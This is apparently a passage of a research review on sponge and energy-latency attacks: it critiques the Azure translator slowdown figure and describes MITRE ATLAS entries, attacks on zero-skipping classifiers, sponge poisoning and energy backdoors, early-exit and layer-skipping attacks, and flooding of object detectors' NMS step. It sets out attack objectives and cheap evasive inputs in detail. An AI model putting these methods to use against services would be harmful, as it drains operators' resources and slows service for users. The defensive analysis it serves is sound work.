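The baseline is a much bigger problem. Microsoft's page on the current service gives a typical response time of 150 to 300 milliseconds for texts of up to 100 characters. Destin Joy gave the same range on Microsoft's help forum in August 2020, around the time of the test, in reply to Martin (2020), *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services*. Six seconds is 20 to 40 times as long, which is close to the white-box factors for translation.

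Two other facts make the one-millisecond figure doubtful. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time, so a request could make the round trip only if the data centre were within 100 kilometres. The team says only that it was on the same continent. On the team's own GPU, no translator averaged less than about 50 milliseconds on natural text, even for much shorter sentences.

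The length of the translations also suggests a factor in the tens. A 50-character input normally produces a translation of about the same length, and processing time grows roughly in proportion to the output. An output of 2,000 to 5,000 characters should therefore take up to 40 to 100 times as long. Taking 6,000 times as long would require an output of about 300,000 characters.

Shumailov and colleagues don't explain how they measured the baseline. Azure may have answered the natural sentences from a cache, or the figure may contain a mistake in units, like the mislabelled GPU times elsewhere in the paper, but both explanations are guesses. The estimated damage depends heavily on the baseline. If 1% of requests were attack inputs, the mean response time would rise 61-fold if each attack input took 6,000 times as long as a normal one, but only by 19% to 39% if it took 20 to 40 times as long.

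The team could not measure Azure's energy use, but they infer that it also rose by a factor in the thousands, because energy and time had risen together on their own hardware. This inference depends on the same baseline, and a response time can include waiting, which uses little energy. They also did not measure how long other customers waited, so the test shows that a single request can be slow, but not that an attacker could deny the service to anyone else.

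They expect longer inputs to have a greater effect. In response time, there was little room for that. Joy gave a maximum latency of 13 seconds, after which the customer receives a timeout response, and six seconds is already nearly half of this. (Microsoft's current limit is 15 seconds for its standard models.)

Others have nevertheless repeated the figure of 6,000. Schneier (2022), in *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, reprinted the abstract that contains it and added that some hardware would shut down from overheating. The original paper reports overheating and driver crashes only on the team's own GPUs, not at Azure. In July 2026, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* still cited a rise in response time from about one millisecond to several seconds.

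Azure's translator has changed since the test. According to Microsoft's *Azure Translator Text translation*, customers now choose between a conventional translation model and a large language model for each request. The old measurements may not hold for either model. Other researchers may have tested live services since 2021, but this report does not include a search for such tests.

### Disclosure and the MITRE entry

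Shumailov and colleagues told Microsoft about the vulnerability and shared a draft of the paper with the Azure team. They write that sponge examples were then added to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI through a joint effort with Microsoft. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had released the catalogue with Microsoft in October 2020. Microsoft announced it under its earlier name, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020).

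MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* only collects known techniques and offers no way to rank the risks, so a place in the catalogue doesn't mean that an attack is severe. The entry also isn't independent confirmation of the Azure result, because the contributors named in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* include many Microsoft employees and Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote the sponge paper.

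The matrix later became ATLAS. In an early edition, MITRE put sponge examples under *Cost Harvesting*. In the newer *Cost Harvesting* entry, MITRE distinguishes between sending many queries that each take little compute, sending a few that take a lot, and planting prompts that make an AI agent use up resources. MITRE now lists sponge examples under *Resource-Intensive Queries*, together with long inputs, requests for extremely long outputs and prompts that require complex reasoning.

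The strings from the Azure test could also fit under MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*, which covers attempts to degrade or shut down a service, including with inputs that need large amounts of useless computation. The category depends on whether the attacker wants to run up the victim's bill or make other users wait.

In September 2025, MITRE began grading techniques by the evidence that they work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, an outside site that republishes ATLAS data, lists Cost Harvesting as feasible, the lowest of the three grades. The Azure test arguably justifies "demonstrated", regardless of the correct slowdown figure, because its target was a commercial service and the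 translations ran to thousands of characters.

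## Image classifiers on hardware that skips zeros

Attack inputs slowed translators by changing how many tokens they read and wrote, but image classifiers don't have this weakness. The surrounding software usually crops or scales every picture to a fixed size, and the network then runs once. A sponge example therefore needs as many multiplications as a photograph, though the number that involve a zero can differ. On a simulated chip that skips zeros, Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use by only 1 to 3%. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020), Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan slowed image classifiers on a different simulated chip by up to 59%.

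### Where the zeros come from

Each unit in such a network adds up values from the layer before, multiplied by learned weights, and passes the sum through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A unit's activation is its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so a sum of 2.3 stays 2.3 and a sum of −1.7 becomes 0. Density is the share of activations that are not zero, or 1 minus the activation sparsity. In the four networks that Krithivasan and colleagues attacked, between 48% and 74% of activations were zero.

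The next layer multiplies each activation by many weights, so when an activation is zero, a chip can skip all of those multiplications without changing the answer. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the designers of Cnvlutin, an early chip of this kind, found that on average 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. Skipping them raised the chip's throughput by a factor of 1.37.

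Developers often delete unimportant weights, which leaves zeros in the same places for every image, so an attacker can't remove them by changing the image. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 GPU, which can run faster if two of every four weights are zero. The attack only works if the hardware or software skips zero activations and the network produces them. Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions that almost never output exactly zero, so an attacker has very little to gain.

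### Maximising the activations

Shumailov and colleagues looked for images that make the activations in every layer as large as possible. They minimised

−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l, and ‖a_l‖₂ is its norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects this sum and adjust all of them together. The team used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, for these adjustments. They also tried their genetic algorithm, which mixed pixels from two parent images and altered only 1% of them at random, because noise over the whole image brought back the zeros.

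The attacks targeted seven networks that sort photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The table gives energy use on the simulated chip as a multiple of the energy used for natural images. The last column gives the energy used for natural images as a share of what the same chip would need if it didn't skip or compress zeros.

| Network | Random noise | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | Natural image, share of full cost |
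|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.960 | 1.001 | 1.031 | 0.871 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.970 | 1.002 | 1.026 | 0.842 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.984 | 1.005 | 1.022 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.980 | 1.016 | 1.036 | 0.755 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.989 | 1.017 | 1.022 | 0.711 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.995 | 1.021 | 1.012 | 0.747 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.950 | 0.993 | 1.029 | 0.821 |

Shumailov and colleagues summarise the increase in energy use as 1 to 3%, although it was slightly higher on DenseNet-121. On MobileNet, the images from the genetic algorithm used less energy than ordinary photographs.

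The introduction to the 2020 version reports an increase of "up to 8%" for vision, but its results section already gives 1 to 3%. The larger figure probably compares sponge examples with random noise. On MobileNet, the L-BFGS images took 8.3% more energy to process than noise, the largest such difference in the table. Noise is a misleading baseline for images because, unlike random text, it takes less energy to process than natural input.

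On real hardware, differences of this size are hard to detect. The GPU energy readings had a standard deviation of over 15%, too much for the team to evaluate them. The main text of the 2021 version says that the GPU readings differ significantly and refers to an appendix, but the only significant result there is for an ordinary processor. On that processor, the team ran about 30,000 images through MobileNet until the temperature settled. Sponge examples then used 1.5% more energy, and 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image were enough to show a difference. The appendix doesn't name the baseline for the 1.5%. It gives over 7% for the simulated chip, which again fits a comparison with noise, so the increase over photographs may be less than 1.5%.

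Natural images also vary in how many zeros they produce, depending on their subject. On ResNet-18, the classes with the fewest zeros were "greenhouse" and "howler monkey", and those with the most were "wing" and "spotlight". Classes that were dense, meaning they had few zeros, tended to be dense on other networks too. Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker could therefore just send photographs from the dense classes. On the ResNets, they struggled to make sponge examples denser than the densest photographs.

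Blind attacks had even less effect. When the team reused L-BFGS images on another network, density was at most about two percentage points higher than with natural images, and on MobileNet it was slightly lower.

### The most an image could cost

The last column of the table sets a limit on this attack. At worst, an image leaves the chip nothing to skip, and the chip then uses as much energy as it would without the optimisation. If a natural image uses a share r of that full cost, then

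k ≤ 1/r

For ResNet-18, r is 0.871, so no image can use more than 1/0.871 = 1.15 times the energy of a natural one. For DenseNet-161, r is 0.711 and the limit is 1.41 times. Both limits assume that the circuits for skipping zeros use no extra energy when there are no zeros to skip.

Under attack, both networks stayed well below the energy they would use if the hardware skipped no zeros. The L-BFGS images raised ResNet-18 from 0.871 of that maximum to 0.899, about a fifth of the way to 1, and DenseNet-161 from 0.711 to 0.726, about a twentieth of the way.

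An attack on DenseNet-161 also can't raise energy use to the full 1.41 times that of a natural image, because some of the network's activations are zero for every possible image. Shumailov and colleagues calculated the range that each activation can take and found that at most 81.1% of the network's values can be non-zero, compared with 75.1% for natural images. In their results, the energy saved is almost exactly proportional to the share of zeros. Skipping zeros saves 28.9% of the energy on natural images, which have 24.9% zeros, so it would still save about 22% on an image with the minimum of 18.9%. An attack could therefore raise energy use to at most about 1.10 times that of a natural image. The same calculation for ResNet-18, where up to 98.1% of values can be non-zero, gives 1.13.

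### Counting zeros and keeping the label

Krithivasan and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2020, two months before the first version of the sponge paper. They wanted an attack that could run unnoticed for a long time, so they required the network to give each altered image the same label it gave the original, even if that label was wrong. In one set of experiments, they also limited how much the image could change.

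They minimised the sum of two terms:

L(x) = −E(x)/N + c × CE(x)

E(x) estimates the number of non-zero activations for image x, and N is the number of units in the network. CE(x) is a standard penalty that grows as the network becomes less confident in the original label, and c sets its weight. A plain count has no useful gradient because each activation's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the activation leaves zero. Krithivasan and colleagues replaced that jump with tanh(βa), which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the activation a grows. A larger β makes the rise steeper and the estimate closer to a true count. They also gave more weight to layers that take more time or energy.

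The norm that Shumailov and colleagues maximised is a poorer measure of the chip's work. In a layer with four activations, the values 3, 0, 0, 0 have a norm of 3, while 1, 1, 1, 1 have a norm of 2 but need four times as many multiplications.

Krithivasan and colleagues tested four networks on a simulator of Cnvlutin, with images of handwritten digits, small colour pictures and ImageNet photographs.

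| Change to the image | Sparsity divided by | Running time multiplied by | Average increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.16 to 1.52 | 1.12 to 1.43 | 19% |
| Any size | 1.55 to 1.82 | 1.37 to 1.59 | 48% |

Even the average with limited changes is several times what Shumailov and colleagues achieved. The better objective may explain some of this, but the share of zeros that each simulated chip could skip probably matters more. In ResNet-18, about 40% of values are zero just after a ReLU, but only 13% are zero across the whole network, because most other steps produce hardly any zeros. Shumailov and colleagues' simulator saves energy roughly in proportion to this network-wide share. Cnvlutin's running time depends on the activations entering each layer, and at least 48% of those were zero in these networks.

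Krithivasan and colleagues' example of VGG16, an older image network, fits this explanation. It starts with 45 to 50% zeros, and the attack divides that share by 1.79, leaving about 27%. The non-zero share rises 1.4 times, from about 53% to 73%, and the running time rises nearly as much. A self-driving car that could process 30 frames in 600 milliseconds would then process only 21 in that time.

They report energy only as the energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by running time. When changes to the image were limited, this product rose by 32% on average and running time rose by 19%. Dividing 1.32 by 1.19 gives an energy increase of about 11%.

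To attack without access to the target's internals, they made images on one network and sent them to three others. The loss of sparsity was only 10 to 12% smaller than in a direct attack on each target, but accuracy dropped by nearly 60%. To restore the original labels, they added a second stage that repeatedly queried the target and made further small changes to the images. This stage changed sparsity by at most 2%, and an attacker who doesn't care about the labels can skip it.

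The three types of defence tested did little against the attack: setting small activations to zero, retraining the network on attack images, and compressing or coarsening the input. Reducing the attack's effect on sparsity by even 8% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4%.

### Why nearly blank images work

Müller and Quiring repeated the L-BFGS and genetic attacks and noticed that both produced images with large areas of flat colour. The ImageNet photographs with the densest activations also had large plain surfaces. Müller and Quiring traced the link between flat areas and dense activations to a sequence of three steps that recurs throughout these networks.

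The first step is convolution, which slides small pattern detectors over the image. An image without edges or texture gives every detector a weak response, so the outputs cluster near zero. The second step, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts each detector's outputs by amounts fixed during training. The third step, ReLU, sets any negative values to zero.

For each detector, there is a threshold θ above which an output stays positive after the second step:

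θ = μ − β√(σ + ε)/γ

Here μ and σ are the average and variance of that detector's outputs during training, β and γ are the learned shift and scale, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Müller and Quiring found that the threshold θ is more often negative than positive in common networks. If θ is −0.1, a plain image with outputs between −0.05 and 0.05 keeps all of them nonzero, because they all exceed the threshold. A detailed image with outputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 keeps only 55% nonzero. If θ were 0.1, all of the plain image's outputs would become zero, but positive thresholds are less common. Random noise has no flat areas, so its outputs are widely spread and many become zero.

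The mechanism suggests two attacks that need no optimisation. The first is to run a collection of photographs through any similar network and keep those that produce the densest activations. The second is to draw every pixel from a narrow bell curve around one brightness, with a standard deviation of 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. These images are almost blank but differ slightly from one another, so a filter that blocks repeated images would not catch them. The table gives average densities just after ReLU.

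| Network | All ImageNet test photographs | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | Densest 100 photographs | Nearly blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
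| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

The nearly blank images did best on three networks and came within 0.005 of the best method on three others. They were clearly behind only on DenseNet-201. The older methods took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, depending on the network. Choosing a dense photograph took less than eight seconds, and generating a nearly blank image took almost no time. Both kinds of image also raised the density of networks other than the one used to select or tune them, so a blind attacker could use them.

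Müller and Quiring did not measure energy, but Shumailov and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 allow a rough estimate. In those results, raising the density after ReLU from 0.596 to 0.685 increased simulated energy use by 3.1%. At that rate, a nearly blank image would use about 4% more energy than a photograph, so the attack's effect on the victim barely changed even though it became thousands of times faster to prepare.

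A stronger attack would have to keep more activations positive in the later layers, where the input has less influence. Müller and Quiring also point out that the first layer's detectors respond to different patterns, so no single image can match them all.

### Spiking networks

The networks described so far have a fixed workload that hardware can reduce by skipping zeros, but spiking networks have no fixed workload. A unit fires only when its incoming pulses push it over a threshold, and the chip then performs one small operation for each connected unit. If nothing fires, the chip does almost no work, so an attacker has more room to increase the workload.

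*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026) tests this on recordings from event cameras, which register only changes in brightness, and from a simulated ear. These inputs are ones and zeros, nearly all zeros. In the first attack, a white-box attacker calculates which entries of each recording to flip to make units fire as often as possible without changing the predicted class. In the second, the attacker prepares one pattern of flips in about a minute and applies it to every recording, for example through a tampered sensor driver or a light in the camera's view.

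| Task | Operations, tailored attack | Operations, fixed pattern | Accuracy before | Accuracy with fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 | 1.19 | 98.2% | 90.2% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 | 1.24 | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60 | 1.09 | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The tailored attack on gestures has the highest factor of any attack in this section, though it flipped only about 0.11% of the input. Across all three tasks, the tailored attack kept the predicted class for at least 98% of inputs. But the attacker must run a long optimisation between the sensor and the network for every recording, which is unrealistic on a small device. The fixed pattern avoids this but lowers accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, which a user might notice before the battery drain.

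The energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for the Loihi-1 chip. The extra energy per input ranges from 14 microjoules to 13.24 millijoules. For gestures, the fixed pattern adds 808 microjoules to the roughly 9 millijoules an input normally uses. At one input per second, the extra energy comes to about 7 watt-hours in a year, roughly half of one phone charge. The estimates leave out the power a chip draws when idle, so a whole device's energy use would increase by a smaller factor than the number of operations.

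### Sponge poisoning

An attacker who takes part in training can make a network produce few zeros for every image. Cinà and colleagues call this sponge poisoning. In their main scenario, a company sends its data to an outside firm for training and checks only the accuracy of the finished model. They also consider training shared among many parties, where the attacker controls only a few of the updates.

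Ordinary training adjusts the weights w to minimise a loss L, which measures the network's errors. The attacker subtracts a second term:

minimise Σ_D L(x, y, w) − λ Σ_P E(x, w)

The first sum runs over the whole training set D, with images x and their correct labels y. The second runs over P, the part of the data for which the attacker controls the updates. E estimates how many units fire (have nonzero activations), and λ sets the weight of the attack relative to accuracy. Because the objective still includes the first sum, the network still learns to classify correctly.

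For each activation φ, the estimate adds

φ² / (φ² + σ)

where σ is now a small constant chosen by the attacker. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds 0, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.99 and an activation of 1 adds 0.9999. Training therefore has a strong reason to move a unit slightly above zero and almost none to push it further. Cinà and colleagues chose this estimate partly because the norm in the original sponge attack rewards large activations. Large activations conflict with weight decay, a common part of training that keeps weights small.

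Cinà and colleagues tested three datasets and two network designs, and report that poisoning almost completely cancelled the savings from zero-skipping. Changing the share of the data in P had a negligible effect. The most vulnerable parts of the networks were ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

The ceiling of 1/r applies here too, but poisoning gets much closer to it than sponge images do, because training can change the weights, including those that keep some units at zero for every image. If poisoning cancelled all the savings for ResNet-18 on Shumailov and colleagues' simulated chip, energy use would rise by 15% for all traffic, including images from honest users. An attacker who supplied 10% of the traffic as L-BFGS images would raise average energy use by only 0.3%.

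Cinà and colleagues argue that poisoning is also more practical than sending sponge images, because sponge images take too long to compute and a service can block a user who keeps sending similar ones. Müller and Quiring's results weaken the first point, since nearly blank images take almost no time to make. The second point is still reasonable, because a stream of nearly blank images would look suspicious even if no two were identical, while a poisoned model needs no further input from the attacker.

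The victim could look for poisoning by counting zeros on some test images and comparing the result with a trusted model of the same design. Checking energy use against a fixed limit is less reliable, because an attacker can tune the attack to stay just below the limit, as Cinà and colleagues show. They also repaired poisoned models by reversing the sign of the energy term and training further, so that fewer units fired. They conclude that this repair may be too expensive for most users, who often outsource training because they can't afford it. Pruning, which deletes weights or whole units, is another option, since a deleted unit can't fire, but heavy pruning also removes things the network has learned, which lowers accuracy.

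*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) later applied the attack to networks that run on users' own devices, where energy and time are more limited than in a data centre. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes SkipSponge, a method that alters the weights of a finished model, so the attacker needs access to the model but not to its training. An attacker could also create an energy backdoor by applying the energy term only to images with a chosen mark. The model would then use extra energy only when the mark appeared, so it would pass both an accuracy check and a count of zeros on ordinary images.

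## Networks whose workload depends on the input: early exits and object detectors

An ordinary image classifier runs every layer on every picture, so sponge images could add little to its workload. Because many pictures don't need all those layers, engineers have built networks that stop early or skip layers when a picture is easy. An attacker can make these networks run layers they would otherwise skip. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, have a similar weakness in a step that runs after the network has finished.

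### The arithmetic of stopping early

An early-exit network has small classifiers attached between its blocks of layers. After each block, one of them predicts the label. If the prediction's confidence passes a threshold, the network returns it and stops. Otherwise it runs the next block. Some designs instead check the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible labels. The developer chooses the thresholds, and looser ones save more computation but let through more wrong answers.

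Suppose that 80% of inputs stop after one fifth of the network and the rest run all the way through. If a full run costs 1, the mean cost is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

An input that never triggers an exit requires 1 unit of computation. That is five times as much as an easy input requires, but only 1/0.36 = 2.8 times the mean, which is the load the operator will have bought hardware for. If a tenth of the traffic consists of such inputs and the rest is ordinary, the mean rises from 0.36 to 0.424, or by 18%. An attacker would have to supply 56% of the traffic to double the mean.

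The same reasoning covers any classifier that works in two stages. Let the first stage cost c₁ for every input and the second cost c₂ for the share q of ordinary inputs that reach it. An attack input that always reaches the second stage has a cost factor of

k = (c₁ + c₂) / (c₁ + q × c₂)

In the example, c₁ is 0.2, c₂ is 0.8 and q is 0.2. Now take a quick filter that costs 1 and settles 99% of inputs, followed by a large model that costs 100. The mean cost is 2, an attack input costs 101, and k is about 50. The factor can never exceed 1/q, so a first stage that settles nearly all ordinary inputs cheaply also gives an attacker the most to gain by getting past it. (Malware scanners that run a fast check before a slow one have this structure too.)

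### Keeping the network in doubt

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked early-exit networks by making small changes to pictures. They added between 14 and 27 exits to each of three standard image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet), and also used MSDNet, which has early exits by design. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

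Attacks that make a classifier give wrong answers were nearly useless for slowing it down. One of them cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 10%, yet the network stopped earlier than before. The exit test checks only the confidence of a prediction, and the wrong predictions had high confidence.

Hong and colleagues therefore wrote an attack, DeepSloth, that makes every exit unsure. It looks for a change v to the picture x that minimises

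Σ CE(F_i(x + v), u)

Here F_i is the prediction at exit i, and the sum runs over all the early exits. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far the prediction is from u, a distribution that gives every label the same probability. With ten classes, a perfect attack would leave each label at 10%, the lowest confidence and highest entropy possible. The attack may change each pixel value by at most 3% of its range, so a person would be unlikely to notice.

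Hong and colleagues report the results as "efficacy", the area under a curve that shows what share of pictures has finished by each fraction of the network's full computation. Efficacy equals 1 minus the mean fraction used, so an efficacy of 0.77 means that the average picture uses about 23% of the full computation. The factors in the table come from this conversion and are approximate, because Hong and colleagues interpolate between exits when they calculate the area.

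| Network | Pictures | Efficacy before | Efficacy under attack | Approximate k | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 8.5 | 85%, 17% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 87%, 12% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 88%, 13% |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 2.6 | 55%, 7% |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 57%, 6% |
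| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 1.6 | 57%, 2% |

The attack prevented almost all early exits in all six cases, so the differences in k come almost entirely from how much computation the network saved before the attack. k is higher on CIFAR-10, the easier task. The accuracy losses would reveal the attack, but it doesn't depend on them. When Hong and colleagues shifted the target distribution slightly towards the correct label, VGG-16 kept 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an efficacy of only 0.02.

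Making a perturbation for one picture takes several forward and backward passes through the network, so the attacker does more computing than the victim. An attacker who sends their own pictures to a service doesn't need a perturbation, because some ordinary photographs already run through every layer and would require just as much computation from the victim. DeepSloth is more useful to someone who has to work with another person's pictures, such as an intruder who has taken over a camera.

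In their most practical test, a small device runs MSDNet up to the first exit and sends a picture to the cloud only if the prediction is not confident enough. The round trip takes about 11 milliseconds even to a nearby data centre. Without an attack, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 67% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, so the network delay averaged 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. The attack raised these shares to 96% and 99.97%, and both average delays to about 11 milliseconds.

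The abstract gives the latency amplification as 1.5 to 5 times, but the network delay on CIFAR-10 rose about twentyfold. The lower figures compare the victim's extra delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each picture using a data-centre GPU. The twentyfold figure excludes the neural network's computing time, so the total response time would increase by a smaller factor.

An attacker could compute one pattern in advance and add it to every image, but this was much less effective than computing a pattern for each image. It lowered VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62, which makes k about 1.7, and MSDNet's from 0.89 to 0.85. A pattern computed for a single class of images worked better, lowering VGG-16's efficacy to 0.47. Random noise of the same strength lowered efficacy by at most about 3%.

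### Attacking an unfamiliar network, and training against the attack

DeepSloth images keep some of their effect on networks the attacker has never seen. Images made using MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, a k of about 1.6, but images made using VGG-16 hardly affected MSDNet. Images made using a substitute VGG-16 lowered the victim's efficacy to 0.66 when the substitute was trained on a tenth of the victim's training data, to 0.45 when it was trained on half, and to 0.63 when it was trained on a related set of images with different classes.

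Sponge sentences reused on other translators had worked only about as well as random text. These images, however, slowed VGG-16 much more than random noise did, so some of the optimisation's effect carries over between models.

The usual protection against altered pictures is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Hong and colleagues tried several versions on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10.

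| Training | Efficacy, ordinary pictures | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Accuracy, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Against wrong-answer attacks | 0.61 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Against DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Against both | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% |

Training against DeepSloth halves k, from about 4.3 to 2.2, and keeps most of the savings on ordinary pictures. But the network loses 17 points of accuracy and remains open to attacks that cause wrong answers. Defending against both kinds of attack raises the mean computation for an ordinary picture from 0.23 to 0.39, so the operator needs 70% more computation all the time to reduce the effect of an attack that may never come. On these numbers, it would often be cheaper to buy spare capacity. Hong and colleagues instead suggest flagging users whose pictures go past the early exits much more often than ordinary ones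 do.

### Networks that skip layers

Other networks save work by skipping optional parts. A small gate before each part computes a score, and the part runs only if the score passes a threshold. *ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020), published a few months before DeepSloth, describes an attack on such networks. The attack uses the network's intermediate values as a guide to its energy use and adjusts the input image until more parts run. The paper reports restoring up to 100% of the arithmetic that the gates had saved.

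Figures given as "up to" are maximums. *GradMDM* (2023) compares ILFO, DeepSloth and a newer attack of its own on two networks, SkipNet and SACT, and on a version of SkipNet made more efficient by further training (HRL). Each percentage is the share of the saved arithmetic that the attack restored.

| Network | Pictures | ILFO | DeepSloth | GradMDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | ImageNet | 81.4% | not tested | 99.3% |
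| SACT | ImageNet | 91.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| SkipNet with HRL | ImageNet | 49.6% | not tested | 73.4% |
| SkipNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | not tested | 99.1% |
| SACT | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| SkipNet with HRL | CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | not tested | 30.0% |

Gates are harder to attack together than one at a time. SkipNet has 32 gates, and changing the image to open one can close another, so a simple attack keeps switching the same gates back and forth. GradMDM removes the part of each adjustment that would close open gates and concentrates on closed gates near their threshold. The HRL version of SkipNet still kept 70% of its computational savings on CIFAR-10 under this attack.

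An attack can at most restore all the arithmetic a network normally saves. If the network saves half, as a SkipNet that Hong and colleagues tested did, a restored share of 100% only doubles the arithmetic. GradMDM takes about 1.2 seconds on a powerful desktop GPU to alter one ImageNet picture, far longer than a classifier normally takes to process it. Like DeepSloth, it can leave the answers intact. With an extra term for the correct label, it restored 99.3% of the saved arithmetic while SkipNet's accuracy stayed at its original 77.5%.

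Text classifiers can also have early exits. Some stop once several exits in a row agree. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe an attack called SAME that pushes neighbouring exits towards different answers, so that the count of agreements keeps resetting to zero. They also describe SlowFormer, which targets image models that discard uninformative parts of a picture during processing. A small patch in one corner of the picture makes the model keep most of what it would have discarded.

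How much these attacks matter depends on how many classifiers in use have such shortcuts, which the experiments don't establish. Hong and colleagues mention Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, as a possible target of slowdown attacks, but they tested research networks on research images. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write that the field "has embraced" networks that adapt their work to the input. This describes a trend in design rather than how many products use such networks. They also note that a sustained attack can make an adaptive network do more work than the plain one it replaced, presumably because the exit tests and gates themselves require some computation.

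### Flooding an object detector

Object detectors such as the widely used YOLO family run a fixed amount of network computation for a given picture size. The network outputs thousands of boxes that might contain an object, each with a confidence score, and the software drops those below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same car or pedestrian. A final step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the boxes that are left.

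The work in this step depends on what the picture contains. Suppose that 100 boxes form five separate clusters of 20. The first round compares the best box with 99 others and removes 19 duplicates, the second makes 79 comparisons, and the total comes to 295. If none of the 100 boxes overlap, each round removes only the box it has just kept, and the total is 4,950. For n boxes without overlaps it is

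n(n − 1)/2

so ten times as many boxes need about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, were the first to use this against a detector's speed. They had begun with the original sponge attack, but it failed on YOLO because most of the network's internal values were not zero to begin with. (They call the running time of NMS factorial in the number of boxes. It is quadratic, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say, because the comparisons in successive rounds add up rather than multiply.)

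The attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame. The pattern is designed to lift as many boxes as possible over the confidence threshold, keep those boxes small so that they rarely overlap, and preserve the detector's original detections. The first and third aims conflict. With no weight on preserving the original detections, 19,200 boxes reached NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With some weight on preserving them, the number of boxes fell to about 13,800 and the detector found 56%. In the second case, the phantom objects appeared near the edges of the picture, because the real objects in driving scenes are mostly in the middle.

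In the setting that Shapira and colleagues consider the best balance, each frame took 45% longer to process and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate test on video, the rate fell from about 40 frames a second to about 16. Patterns of random colours did not slow the detector and even shortened the NMS step.

*Overload* (2023) describes a stronger version that steers phantom objects into parts of the picture with few boxes, where they are least likely to overlap. On a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, an attack image took about ten times as long to process as a normal one. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, and the paper leaves attacks without that knowledge to future work.

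### Training a detector to ignore phantoms

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can't Slow me Down* that the obvious protection, a limit on the number of boxes, has no single setting that suits every use, because a high limit still admits many phantoms and a low one discards real objects in a crowd or a traffic jam. They propose Underload, a form of adversarial training that teaches the detector not to produce the phantoms.

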